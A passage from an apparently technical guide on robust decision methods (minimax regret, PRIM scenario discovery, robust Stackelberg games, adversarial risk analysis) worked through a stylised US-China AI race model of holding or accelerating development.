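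Even that can leave too many policies. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) reports that a problem with five goals can have hundreds of undominated solutions, more than people can take in from a chart. Analysts can group similar policies, or use decision trees to find what the preferred ones have in common. This is manageable with only 24 policies, but it becomes harder once levers have multiple settings, such as ten levels of strictness for chip controls.

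Osika and colleagues also cite research showing that people often work out their preferences only when they face a choice. Officials may therefore struggle to set every threshold before the first run. A sensible compromise is for them to fix in advance only the limits they regard as non-negotiable, then weigh the remaining trade-offs on the record after seeing the set.

### Catastrophes and equal counting

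Satisficing and the plain mean weight every future equally, which works badly when a few futures are far worse than the rest. Suppose that in 1 percent of the ensemble's futures, any acceleration makes catastrophe certain, so c is 360, the loss used earlier to convert survey answers into c.

- The share of futures in which a policy meets its thresholds changes by at most 1 percentage point.
- The mean advantage of holding grows from 0.1 to 1.8.
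- The largest regret from accelerating jumps from 49.5 to 359.5.
- Maximin still prefers accelerating by 4 points.

The possibility of catastrophe would barely affect the results of a satisficing study but would almost entirely determine those of a minimax regret study. Analysts often soften the minimax regret criterion by using the 90th percentile of regret instead of the maximum, but this could discard the catastrophic futures. The safest treatment is to report catastrophic risk as a separate goal with its own limit, so that gains elsewhere cannot offset it unnoticed.

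Another option is to weight the futures. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) give each future a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs in the ensemble. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to 1, so an analyst can change one without changing the others. The analyst multiplies each regret by the weight of its future before finding the largest.

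Suppose officials give a weight of 0.8 to futures in the original ensemble in which China holds and c exceeds 40, and a weight of 1 to all others. The largest weighted regret from accelerating then falls to 39.6, just below the 40 from holding, so the choice switches to accelerating. Officials would need a good reason for choosing 0.8, and Dominitz and Manski have yet to study how real decision-makers would choose such numbers.

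Weighting each future's payoff by how seriously officials take that future does not fix maximin, because it can make the future they take least seriously the worst case. For example, a payoff of 60 with a weight of 0.1 becomes 6, which is lower than a payoff of 34 with full weight.

Dominitz and Manski also allow for futures that nobody has thought of. The analyst gives "none of the above" a weight and sets bounds on how much better or worse each policy could do there. If the weight is 0.12, and accelerating could turn out up to 360 worse than holding and holding up to 100 worse than accelerating, the weighted regrets are 43.2 for accelerating and 12 for holding. With the weights from the previous example, accelerating now has the larger maximum weighted regret, 43.2 against 40, so the choice returns to holding. This is a version of the precautionary principle, which favours options less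 exposed to unpleasant surprises. It supports holding only if the worst surprises would come from accelerating. Someone who fears that falling behind could be just as disastrous would set both bounds at 360, and the policies would tie.

### The expected-utility objection

Many decision theorists would reject all this as an elaborate way to avoid stating probabilities. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. These theorists would have analysts state a prior (their probabilities before further evidence), or a set of priors if they are unsure, and calculate from there.

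The objection has force because the criteria contain hidden assumptions about what is likely. Taking the mean over the ensemble assumes that China is equally likely to hold or accelerate. Minimax regret also contains such an assumption when there are only two policies. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows that, in a choice between a known policy and an uncertain one, minimax regret makes the same choice as a planner whose expectation is the midpoint of the possible range. In the running example, the advantage of accelerating over holding ranges from −49.5 to 40. The midpoint is −4.75, so minimax regret selects hold.

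Adding a policy can also change how minimax regret ranks the existing ones, even if the new policy isn't chosen. If we add a sabotage policy that beats accelerating by 15 whenever China accelerates, but does 60 worse than holding whenever China holds, the largest regret from holding rises to 55, while accelerating stays at 49.5 and sabotage is at 60 or more. Minimax regret now selects accelerating instead of holding, although the payoffs of both are unchanged. An expected-utility ranking of the two would be unaffected.

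Manski replies that Savage's theorem interprets choices but does not prescribe them. It derives a probability distribution from a person's hypothetical choices, and that distribution need not correspond to anything in the world. A government that does not know whether China would hold learns nothing about China from the axioms, because it could satisfy them with any prior, including a badly mistaken one.

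Officials can express their uncertainty more honestly with a set of priors, known as imprecise probabilities, but this does not always settle the choice. Averaged over the other inputs, accelerating is better if the probability that China holds is below about 50 percent. If officials agree that it is between 20 and 40 percent, they should accelerate and need no other criterion. If they can say only that it is between 30 and 70 percent, they still need a rule, and the conflict between worst-case payoff and regret returns, now in expected values. Accelerating has the higher worst expected payoff (26.2 against 21.3), but holding has the lower maximum expected regret (4.9 against 5.1).

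Robustness criteria are still necessary despite this objection. But because of it, a study should report the probability at which its recommendation would change, whichever criterion it uses, so that readers can apply their own views about China.

### A rule for practice

Analysts should fix the criterion, and any penalty or weights, when they fix the thresholds. If policies nearly tie, as they do above, someone who sets λ later can pick a value that favors the policy they prefer.

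They should also report at least one other criterion that can rank the policies differently. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate study, chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret and also considers the one with the smallest mean regret. This pair is useful because maximum regret depends only on the future where a policy's regret is largest, while mean regret depends on every future. Reporting mean payoff alongside mean regret would add nothing, since the two always rank policies in the same order.

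When the criteria disagree, analysts should identify which futures cause the disagreement. In the running example, both options have their worst outcomes, the ones maximin compares, when China accelerates, while the largest regret from accelerating occurs when China holds. Under either criterion, officials would accelerate if they knew that China would accelerate and hold if they knew that it would hold. Evidence about China's choice would therefore do more to resolve the disagreement than further argument about which criterion is right.

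## Finding the conditions in which a policy fails

A ranking of policies does not show where the best one fails. Scenario discovery finds that out in five steps:

1. Run the policy in every future in the ensemble.
2. Label each future a success or a failure, using thresholds that officials fixed in advance.
3. Search for a simple region of the inputs that contains many failures and few successes.
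4. Check that the region is not an accident of the sample.
5. Describe the region in words that officials can use.

People who write scenarios by hand usually start by choosing a few driving forces. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) warn in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* that shortening the list of factors at the start can exclude surprising combinations. Scenario discovery instead varies every factor and then drops the ones that made no difference.

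In the running example, hold fails when g exceeds c, because accelerating then gives a better result whatever China does. That happens in 24.75 percent of the ensemble. Hold can also turn out badly when c exceeds g and China accelerates, but this definition does not count those futures as failures.

### Peeling a box

Most studies search for failure conditions with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. PRIM looks for a box, meaning a set of upper and lower limits on some of the inputs. It starts with a box that holds the whole ensemble and tests cutting a thin slice from the top or bottom of each input's range. It makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the cases still in the box, then repeats this on the smaller box.

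In the running ensemble, a slice of 10 percent gives PRIM six choices for its first cut.

| Slice removed | Failures among the remaining futures |
|---|---|
| c above 45 | 27.5% |
| A − B below 19 | 26.8% |
| 0.5 − x below 0.085 | 26.7% |
| 0.5 − x above 0.365 | 22.8% |
| A − B above 91 | 22.7% |
| c below 5 | 17.3% |

PRIM removes the futures with c above 45, none of which are failures because g never exceeds 40. It then removes those with c above 40.5, which raises the share of failures among the remaining futures to 30.6 percent.

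The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut does limited damage. After peeling, PRIM can paste slices back on if the larger box has at least as high a share of failures. Uncertain Futures, an online guide to these methods, then describes a stage called covering, in which the analyst sets aside the futures in the finished box and searches the rest for a second box.

### Coverage, density and interpretability

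PRIM produces a long series of nested boxes, and the analyst has to choose one. Bryant and Lempert's 2010 paper *Thinking Inside the Box* judges boxes by three measures:

- **Coverage** is the number of failures in the box divided by all the failures in the ensemble.
- **Density** is the number of failures in the box divided by all the futures in the box.
- **Interpretability** is how easily people can understand the box. Analysts usually approximate it by counting the restricted inputs and the number of boxes.

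These measures trade off against each other, and Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, says there is no general formula for combining them. Lempert (2020) therefore presents the search as an interactive process in which the software offers many boxes and the user picks one.

| Box in the running ensemble | Inputs restricted | Density | Coverage |
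|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ensemble | 0 | 25% | 100% |
| c below 20 | 1 | 56% | 90% |
| c below 10 | 1 | 78% | 63% |
| c below 5 | 1 | 92% | 37% |
| c below 10, A − B above 55 | 2 | 93% | 37% |
| c below 10, A − B above 55, 0.5 − x above 0.225 | 3 | 100% | 20% |

"c below 10" is a reasonable choice. It means that hold usually fails when accelerating adds little shared danger. The box with two conditions does no better than "c below 5", so the second condition only makes the box harder to explain.

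The last box has a density of 100 percent because the smallest g inside it is 0.225 × 55, or about 12.4, which is more than any c in the box. But the box contains only 5 percent of the ensemble, so four out of five failures lie outside it, including a future with g at 30 and c at 20.

The 78 percent density still depends on the assumed ranges of the other inputs, so it is not the probability that hold would fail if the real c were below 10. But raising the upper limit of c lowers the overall share of failures without changing the density or coverage of the box "c below 10". Two teams that disagree about how bad a catastrophe could get can therefore still agree on this box.

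### Why boxes fit this boundary poorly

The boundary between success and failure is the surface c = (0.5 − x)(A − B). This surface is slanted and curved, so a box, whose sides are flat and parallel to the axes, can't match it exactly. When A − B is 20, hold stops failing once c exceeds a threshold between 1 and 8, depending on x. When A − B is 100, the threshold is between 5 and 40, so no single limit on c fits both cases.

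Adding the ratio g/c to the data as a new input solves the problem, because the condition "g/c above 1" has a density and a coverage of 100 percent. The analyst can read this ratio from the formula here, but in a bigger model would have to guess which products and ratios might matter and test them.

Most of the misfit comes from the boundary's slant rather than its curve. A flat, tilted boundary that predicts failure when c is below 55(0.5 − x) + 0.225(A − B) − 12.375 reaches 92 percent density and 93 percent coverage.

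This is a reason to rotate the inputs before peeling, as a variant called PCA-PRIM does. It uses principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, to define new axes that combine the original inputs. Taking logarithms first would help in the running example, because it turns the product and ratio into a sum, and a tilted flat surface then describes the boundary exactly. But most rotated axes mean nothing to an official. Uncertain Futures describes a constrained version that combines only inputs of a similar kind.

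### Classification trees and logistic regression

A classification tree splits the futures in two at some value of one input, then splits each group again. The best-known method, CART (Classification and Regression Trees), chooses the split that leaves the two groups as pure as possible. It measures a group's impurity as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of failures, so a group with only failures or only successes scores zero. The first split in the running ensemble would be at about c = 13. Hold fails in 70 percent of the futures below that value and 9 percent of those above it.

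CART runs without human choices, which saves time but gives the analyst only one answer, often split into many boxes. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) compared CART with PRIM on artificial data in which the failures formed a tilted rectangle with blurred edges. PRIM's single box had 79 percent coverage and 80 percent density, while CART's three boxes had 70 percent coverage and 86 percent density. A third method, a tree with slanted splits, reached 80 percent coverage and 84 percent density, but its rules were so convoluted that ter Horst and colleagues still preferred PRIM. The slanted tree had tried only a few directions for each split and missed the four lines that would have outlined the rectangle.

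Logistic regression estimates the chance of failure, p, from a weighted sum of the inputs:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

Each z is an input and each b is a weight. If b₁ is 0.7, raising z₁ by one unit roughly doubles the odds of failure. The method gives a probability of failure instead of a yes or no, and its boundary can run at an angle to the input axes, so it should do well on the running example. If it used the logarithms of the inputs, it could match the true boundary exactly. But because its boundary is flat, it handles separate regions of failure badly.

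*Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) describes a study in which Lamontagne and colleagues ran a climate-economy model 5.2 million times. They labelled a run intolerable if warming, the cost of cutting emissions or climate damage exceeded a set limit. Using logistic regression, they found that warming in 2100 depended mainly on how fast emission cuts grew, which governments can choose, and less on physical unknowns. Researchers studying AI competition would likewise want to know how many failures depend on something a government controls.

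### A real case with 882 runs

The EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* uses the data from Bryant and Lempert's paper. The policy was a target for the United States to get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. The model had nine uncertain inputs, and a run counted as a failure if the policy's economic cost was unacceptably high. Of the 882 runs, 89 were failures.

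| Result | Inputs restricted | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM, end of peeling | 6 | 51% | 100% |
| PRIM, box the analyst chose | 4 | 75% | 77% |
| The same box without its weakest condition | 3 | 76% | 72% |
| CART, best of eight boxes | 2 | 61% | 64% |

The weakest condition concerned the cost of producing biofuel. When the tutorial repeated the search on ten resamples of the data, this condition appeared nine times and three others appeared every time. Resampling alone would have kept it, but the tutorial dropped it because a significance test gave a 16 percent chance that it improved the box only by luck.

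The final box describes the conditions that together make the target too expensive: cheap biomass is scarce, the fallback source of biomass costs more than about $150 a ton, and drivers hardly cut back when fuel prices rise.

The search found no acceptable second box for the other 21 failures. The best candidate had a density of 35.4 percent, well below the tutorial's minimum of 80 percent. (The tutorial calls this minimum a coverage threshold, but 35.4 percent matches 17 failures in 48 runs, and no whole number of failures out of 21 gives that figure.) Nearly a quarter of the failures therefore had no simple description, and researchers should report such a result when they get one.

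### How the search goes wrong

Too few runs can make a box look better than it is. In the sample of five futures drawn earlier, the policy fails only in Future 3. That is also the only future with c below 10 and the only one with A − B above 80, so each of those boxes scores 100 percent on both measures. Over the full ensemble, however, "A − B above 80" has a density of 41 percent.

A hundred futures would still be too few. Each 10 percent slice would hold ten, and about half the time the slice with the lowest A − B would contain no failures. It would then tie with the slice with the highest c, and PRIM's first cut would depend on chance.

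In *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, Arzamasov and Böhm (2019) measured how much PRIM's boxes varied between repeated samples of the same problem, using 33 test problems. They calculated the overlap between two boxes by dividing the volume they shared by the total volume they covered. With 400 runs, the overlap averaged 43 percent, so a second team repeating the study could easily have reported a noticeably different box. In problems with irrelevant inputs, PRIM also put limits on almost three of those inputs on average. With 1,600 runs, the overlap rose only to 47 percent.

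Rule extraction can reduce the number of model runs that PRIM needs. It trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, on the original runs, then uses the forest to label 100,000 new points and runs PRIM on those. With 400 runs, this raised average density from 81 percent to more than 91 percent, about what ordinary PRIM achieved with 1,600. The revised paper, *REDS* (2019), reports that the method needs 50 to 75 percent fewer runs on average. For most race models, adding runs is easier and avoids the forest's errors. Rule extraction makes more sense for slower models, such as Han and colleagues' model of a population of imitating developers.

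PRIM can also settle on a mediocre box because it evaluates only the next cut. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, proposed applying PRIM many times to random samples of the data and keeping the best results. In Arzamasov and Böhm's tests, this hardly changed density at 400 runs but avoided most irrelevant conditions, largely because each search could use only a few inputs.

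Race structure is also difficult for PRIM because it is a category, not a number. Removing one of five structures discards a fifth of the futures in one cut, and the basic version of PRIM tends to favour such large cuts. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen recommend dividing the rise in density by the number of futures removed. Using that rule on a European energy model with 46 uncertain factors of mixed types produced boxes with better coverage and density. Analysts can also search each structure separately, which fits better with reporting results by structure.

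The definition of failure can distort the results more than any of these technical problems. If an analyst counts hold as failing only when accelerating would be better by more than 5 points, the share of failures drops from 24.75 to 15.5 percent, and the density of "c below 10" drops from 78 to 53 percent. In many of the original failures, hold lost by 5 points or less, but these cases were labeled the same as a loss of 30.

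A different kind of threshold can change which inputs matter. By the officials' earlier standard (a prize of at least 50 and a shared cost of at most 5), hold fails in 77 percent of futures when China's choice is back in the ensemble. Two boxes, "China accelerates" and "A − B below 60", together contain every failure and almost no successes. Neither box restricts c, which dominated the earlier search. An analyst who tried both definitions and published only one could make the danger from AI look either decisive or irrelevant.

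### Repairing the policy

Once officials have a box, they can ask whether its conditions are plausible enough to worry about. Of the three values of c derived earlier from survey answers, only the one for 2030 is below 10. Officials who care mainly about the next few years should therefore worry more about the hold policy's weakness than those planning for 2100.

Analysts can also change the policy and test the new version. In the running example, no government would want to fix the "hold" policy by making AI more dangerous, so the fix has to reduce the gain from accelerating. Either a penalty for breaking a verified agreement to hold or an agreement to share the prize would do this.

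| Version of hold | Futures in which it fails |
|---|---|
| No agreement | 24.75% |
| Penalty of 8 for accelerating | 11.4% |
| Prize-sharing that halves A − B | 12.4% |
| Penalty of 16 for accelerating | 4.4% |

The analyst then searches again, because the remaining failures may need a different description. With a penalty of 8, the density of "c below 10" falls to 40 percent. The box with three conditions, which covered only 20 percent of the original failures, now covers 43 percent of the remaining ones, with a density of 97 percent. So the agreement is still weak in races where the shared danger is low, the winner gains a lot and cutting corners gives a large advantage. Officials could increase the penalty or combine it with prize-sharing.

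Each repair also adds unknowns. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, a penalty of 8 deters no better than a penalty of 4 that is certain to be imposed, and the agreement fails in 17 percent of futures instead of 11. The detection rate therefore becomes a new input with its own range in the next round of runs.

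## Allowing for a rival that adapts

Water agencies use RDM to plan for droughts. Building a bigger reservoir does not change how much it rains, but American AI policy can change what China does. If analysts draw China's choice at random, as they would rainfall, they test the policy against a rival that does not react to it.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared how a planner with a limited budget should defend several sites against chance events and against an adversary. The best plan against chance concentrates spending on the sites where it has the most impact, while the best plan against an adversary spreads resources to protect the most vulnerable sites.

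Suppose a disaster would do 100 of damage at one site or 80 at another, and the planner has 20 units of protection, each of which cuts the damage at one site by 2. If a storm has a 70 percent chance of hitting the first site and otherwise hits the second, the planner should put all 20 units at the first, for an expected damage of 66. But an attacker who sees this plan will hit the second site and do 80 of damage. Putting 15 units at the first site and 5 at the second limits the damage to 70 whichever site is hit, which is worse against the storm but better against the attacker.

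Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that analysts should not assess terrorism with methods designed for engineered systems. Terrorists research their options before they act, so the probability of an attack depends partly on the defence.

### Three response rules

The simplest way to include an adaptive rival is to add response rules to the ensemble. In the running example, China might always accelerate, match whatever the United States does, or choose its best reply after seeing the American policy.

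Under all three rules, China accelerates if the United States does. The rules differ only in what China does if the United States holds. If China also holds, the United States does better by c than if it had accelerated, because both countries avoid the shared cost. If China accelerates, the United States does worse by g than if it had accelerated too, as before.

| Response rule | China's reply to hold | Better US policy | Average margin |
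|---|---|---|---|
| Always accelerates | Accelerate | Accelerate, in every future | 12.4 |
| Matches | Hold | Hold, in every future | 25 |
| Best-responds | Hold if c exceeds g, otherwise accelerate | Hold, in 75.25% of futures | 18.2, in favour of hold |

Letting China see the policy first also changes how much trust holding requires. When the countries choose at the same time, the threshold at g = 16 and c = 20 is 80 percent, partly because accelerating against a China that holds pays 56. Under the three response rules, that prize is out of reach because China always answers acceleration with acceleration, which leaves the United States with 40. Holding is then better if the chance that China would hold in reply is greater than:

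g/(g + c)

At c = 20 this is 16/36, or 44 percent.

Testing three rules triples the number of runs, to 3.6 million in the study sized earlier, which is still manageable. Choosing the rules is harder. China might reply slowly, match only part of an American acceleration, or respond in another way, such as the sabotage that Root allows for. If China responded to American acceleration by both accelerating and sabotaging American projects, and this cut the American chance of winning by 0.1, the US payoff at c = 10 would fall from 50 to 42. Analysts can draw such rules from history, theory or games with human players.

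### Leader-follower games

The best-response rule turns the race into a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a policy, and the follower sees it and replies. In the standard solution, the follower picks its best reply and breaks ties in the leader's favour. If the analyst knows both sides' payoffs, the solution is easy to compute. For each possible reply, a computer finds the leader's best policy among those that would lead to that reply, then picks the best of these policies.

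That solution can be fragile. At c = 20, if the United States holds, China gets 60 by holding and 56 by accelerating. A Chinese government that misjudged its payoffs by just over 4 points could therefore accelerate, and the American payoff would fall from 60 to 24.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, guard against such mistakes. They let the follower choose any reply whose payoff is within a margin δ of its best, and the leader plans for the one that would hurt the leader most. The leader does not need to know why the follower falls short. The follower may have misread the leader's policy, or the leader may have misjudged what the follower wants.

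In the running example, holding passes this test only if c is at least g + δ. That is true in 75.25 percent of futures with no margin, 65.25 percent with a margin of 5, and 55.25 percent with a margin of 10.

The extra protection makes large games much harder to solve. Gan and colleagues prove that even a close approximation is NP-hard to compute, so no known method stays fast as the number of options grows. Some other kinds of uncertainty add less difficulty. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) finds that if analysts know only a range for each of the opponent's payoffs, the optimisation problem is about as large as with exact payoffs.

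The rival's attitude to risk can also matter. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) studies games in which each player judges uncertain payoffs with its own degree of caution. In a test with real data from Lobéké National Park, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, so the defender had to move its patrols. Computing even an approximate solution was again NP-hard. This difficulty does not arise in the running example, which has only two countries and two choices.

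### Robust games

Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas introduced robust games in 2006. In a robust game, each player knows only a bounded set of possible payoffs and chooses the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff, given what the others do.

*Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (Radi and Rocca, 2020) adds a scale, r, for the amount of uncertainty, from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. Suppose g is 16 and c could be anywhere from 10 to 10 + 10r. At r = 0, c is 10 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 1, both countries plan for the worst case, c = 20, so mutual holding is an equilibrium. The change comes at r = 0.6, where the worst case reaches 16, the value of g.

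Cooperation is therefore easier when both governments are pessimistic about the shared danger. If China were confident that c was 10, it would still accelerate even if the United States held.

*Robust games* (Radi, 2017) shows that, at such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than some fixed amount by changing its choice in the game without uncertainty. In the example, if c turned out to be 10 after all, each country could have gained 6 by abandoning mutual holding.

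The analyst can find these equilibria by solving an ordinary game with worst-case payoffs. Randolph Hall and coauthors have extended the approach to games with many rounds, which would suit the repeated version of the RAND model.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, proposed supporting only one side, and building a probability model of the other side's decision. An analyst working for the United States would take these steps:

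1. Put a probability distribution on everything the United States does not know about China's payoffs and beliefs.
2. Draw one set of values and work out how China would reply to a given American policy.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of draws that lead to each reply is the estimated probability of that reply.
4. Choose the American policy with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose the United States is sure that its own g is 16 and its own c is 10, but does not know how China sees the race. It uses the running ensemble to represent China's possible views. In four of the five futures sampled earlier, c exceeds g, so a China with those views would hold if the United States held. The estimated chance of China doing so is therefore 80 percent from the five futures and 75.25 percent from the full ensemble.

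At 75.25 percent, holding has an expected payoff of 53.6, compared with 50 for accelerating. The leader-follower game instead favors accelerating if both countries put c at 10. The United States sees the same danger in both calculations, but in this one China might see more danger than the United States does.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this uncertainty about the opponent's values from "concept uncertainty", which is uncertainty about how the opponent makes decisions. Analysts can handle concept uncertainty by assigning a probability to each way of deciding. If the three response rules are equally likely and China's views are as uncertain as before, the chance that China would hold in reply falls to 58 percent. The expected payoff from holding then drops to 49.2, slightly below that from accelerating.

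The main weakness of using adversarial risk analysis here is that its advice is sensitive to probabilities nobody can defend. In a reply published the same year as their article, Brown and Cox (2011) warn that estimating an attacker's probabilities can be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts do not. For instance, a Chinese laboratory could have made a breakthrough that American analysts have not heard about. At c = 10 the advice changes at 61.5 percent, so the analyst should test distributions on both sides of that figure.

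Banks and colleagues reply to a different criticism, that adversarial risk analysis departs from game theory. They show that it gives the same answer as a standard game with incomplete information when the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move. The two methods can give different answers when both sides choose at once.

Computing time can also be a problem. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) notes that the model grows exponentially with the problem's complexity, and that the analyst must also solve the adversary's problem, which is usually just as large.

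### How deeply does the rival think?

To model China's decision when the two countries choose at the same time, an analyst has to guess what China expects the United States to do. That expectation depends on what China thinks the United States expects China to do, and so on. Level-k reasoning cuts off this chain at a chosen depth. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) defines a level-0 player as a player who does not think strategically. A level-1 player assumes its opponent is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes its opponent is at level 1, and so on.

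Banks and colleagues report that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. Each extra level also requires more guesses. By their count, the analyst must assess five sets of utilities or probabilities for a level-1 analysis and seven for a level-2 analysis.

In the running example, the assumption about level 0 matters a great deal, while further levels of reasoning make no difference. The next table shows how often a player at any level above 0 would hold.

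| Assumed behaviour of a level-0 player | Futures in which higher levels hold |
|---|---|
| Always holds | 75.25% |
| Chooses at random, with equal odds | 52.5% |
| Always accelerates | 0% |

If the level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player holds only if c is more than twice g. Players at level 2 and above make the same choice, because each expects it from the level below. An analyst with time for only one more experiment should therefore change the level-0 assumption rather than add a level.

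### Assumptions and costs compared

| Method | What it assumes about the rival | What it costs to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Several response rules | It follows one of the rules on the list | One set of runs per rule |
| Leader-follower game | It sees the policy, believes it, and picks its best or nearly best reply | Little if payoffs are known exactly; can become impractical in large games if near-best replies count |
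| Robust game | It also plans for the worst case, over a known set of payoffs | About as much as an ordinary game with worst-case payoffs |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Its payoffs, beliefs and way of deciding follow distributions the analyst can state | Thousands of simulated decisions per policy, and more as choices multiply |
| Level-k reasoning | It thinks to a known depth, starting from a known level-0 player | One more decision problem per level |

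Several response rules are the best starting point for a race study because they need no probabilities and officials can understand them. The other methods can then supply more realistic rules. For example, a leader-follower game with a margin for error gives a rule in which China usually follows its interests but sometimes misjudges them.

### RDM in security planning

RAND has applied RDM to security problems, though not to an AI race. *Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2007) examines the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002, under which the US government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. The study compares three policies: keeping TRIA, letting it expire, and extending it while requiring insurers to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

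For conventional attacks, keeping the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in place led to better results than letting it expire, at least on the outcomes examined. But TRIA did little about the risks that unconventional attacks pose to businesses and taxpayers. Requiring insurers to cover unconventional attacks, with no other change, had little benefit and could make the programme work less well for conventional ones.

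The final study looked for a way to fix the third policy. According to Insurance Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007), the study found that the requirement could work better if the government gave insurers firmer assurance that they would not have to pay for losses above the programme's $100 billion cap, and lowered the amount they had to pay before federal support began. Lempert called the combination a robust strategy because it dealt with insurers' uncertainty about how much they could lose.

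For this policy, the reactions of insurers and their customers matter most. Terrorists probably do not choose targets according to who will pay for the damage, so it may be reasonable to assume that the policy does not affect attacks. It would be much harder to justify assuming that American AI policy does not affect what China does, because China has strong reasons to monitor that policy.

Weapons stockpiles are closer to the AI case, because an enemy might take them into account. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) tested different mixes of air-launched munitions against many thousands of possible 20-year series of military campaigns. They produced these series with a scenario generator that contained a fast model for assigning weapons to targets.

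The robust strategy depended on both the mix of weapons and the rules for replacing them after each campaign. A planner who compared only stockpiles would have missed the replacement rules. But a generator like this one represents an adaptive enemy only if its rules let the enemy take the American stockpile into account when choosing campaigns. Analysts studying AI competition should check whether their own model lets a rival adapt in this way.

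Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019) gave the US Air Force similar advice in *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, highlighting RDM as a way to plan new capabilities when future threats, technology and budgets are uncertain.

### Is a worst-case rival too pessimistic?

Banks and colleagues list pessimism among the standard criticisms of game theory. If analysts assume that an opponent will always do the most damage it can, they will recommend expensive protection against opponents who are often less ruthless or less calculating.

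In the running example, China can do the most damage by accelerating. At c = 10, the United States then loses 26 if it holds and 16 if it accelerates, so assuming the worst makes both policies look bad but also favors accelerating.

It is better to limit the worst case to replies that the rival might have some reason to choose. With g = 16 and c = 40, China would lose 24 points by accelerating while the United States held. Gan and colleagues' method would ignore that reply unless the analyst thought China could misjudge its interests by more than 24 points. Radi and Rocca's scale serves a similar purpose because an analyst can raise r gradually and report where the advice changes.

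### Publishing a plan without inviting exploitation

A rival can exploit a plan it has read. If c = 10 and the United States announces that it will hold no matter what China does, China can accelerate and get 66, leaving the United States with 34.

Keeping the plan secret would avoid this but would also give up the benefit of moving first. *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game* (2023) notes that a defender who declares a strategy in advance can guide an attacker who responds rationally. The United States could use this advantage by publishing a rule instead of a fixed choice. If it promises to match China's choice to hold or accelerate, China gets 60 by holding and 50 by accelerating, so it should hold. Holding is China's better choice in every future in the ensemble, because c is always a cost.

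This works only if the United States can detect an acceleration and respond in time. If u is the chance that a Chinese acceleration goes unanswered, China should hold as long as u is less than c/g. At c = 10, that limit is 62.5 percent. If half of all accelerations went unanswered, the rule would still keep China holding in about 88 percent of the ensemble's futures.

The threat in this rule is credible, because accelerating is the best reply to a rival that accelerates. The promise is less credible at c = 10, because China knows that the United States would gain 6 by breaking it. Keohane and Zeckhauser describe in *The Ecology of Terror Defense* how an actor can make a threat credible by staking its reputation on it. The United States could make its promise credible in the same way, if it would lose more than 6 from the damage to its reputation when it broke the promise.

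Some details can stay secret even when the rule is public. A government can announce how often it will inspect data centres without saying which ones it will visit next. Analysts should also allow for a rival that cannot see the policy or does not believe it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk and Yin, 2014) models uncertainty about whether the attacker can observe the defender's strategy. An AI study would use the original game, with its 80 percent threshold at c = 20, for futures in which China cannot observe American policy.

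### When signals can be faked

A matching rule depends on knowing what the rival is doing, and the rival may lie. Abraham and colleagues point out that punishments can work only if countries can detect when their rivals are not cooperating.

A Chinese announcement that it is holding would prove nothing, because China benefits from being believed whether or not the announcement is true. At c = 20, restraint by the United States raises China's payoff from 24 to 60 if China is holding, and from 40 to 56 if it is secretly accelerating.

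A costly signal can be more convincing. Suppose that China can persuade the United States to hold only by doing something that lowers China's payoff by 18, such as giving up some computing capacity. If China then accelerated, it would get 56 − 18 = 38, less than the 40 it would get if both countries accelerated. If it held, it would get 42, so it would send the signal only if it meant to hold.

The signal works only if a country loses more than g but less than c by sending it. At c = 10 and g = 16, no loss meets both conditions, so a sacrifice that is equally large for honest and dishonest countries cannot distinguish them. Inspections can, because a country that is secretly accelerating risks exposure and punishment by admitting inspectors, while a country that is holding loses much less.

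## Combining games played by people with formal models

A computer can test a policy against every response rule on the analyst's list, but it cannot add a rule that the analyst did not think of, as people playing a game sometimes can. In a policy wargame, players take the roles of governments or companies and decide how to respond to an invented crisis. They try moves that the designers did not expect, misread each other, and argue about their choices aloud, so an analyst can hear their reasons.

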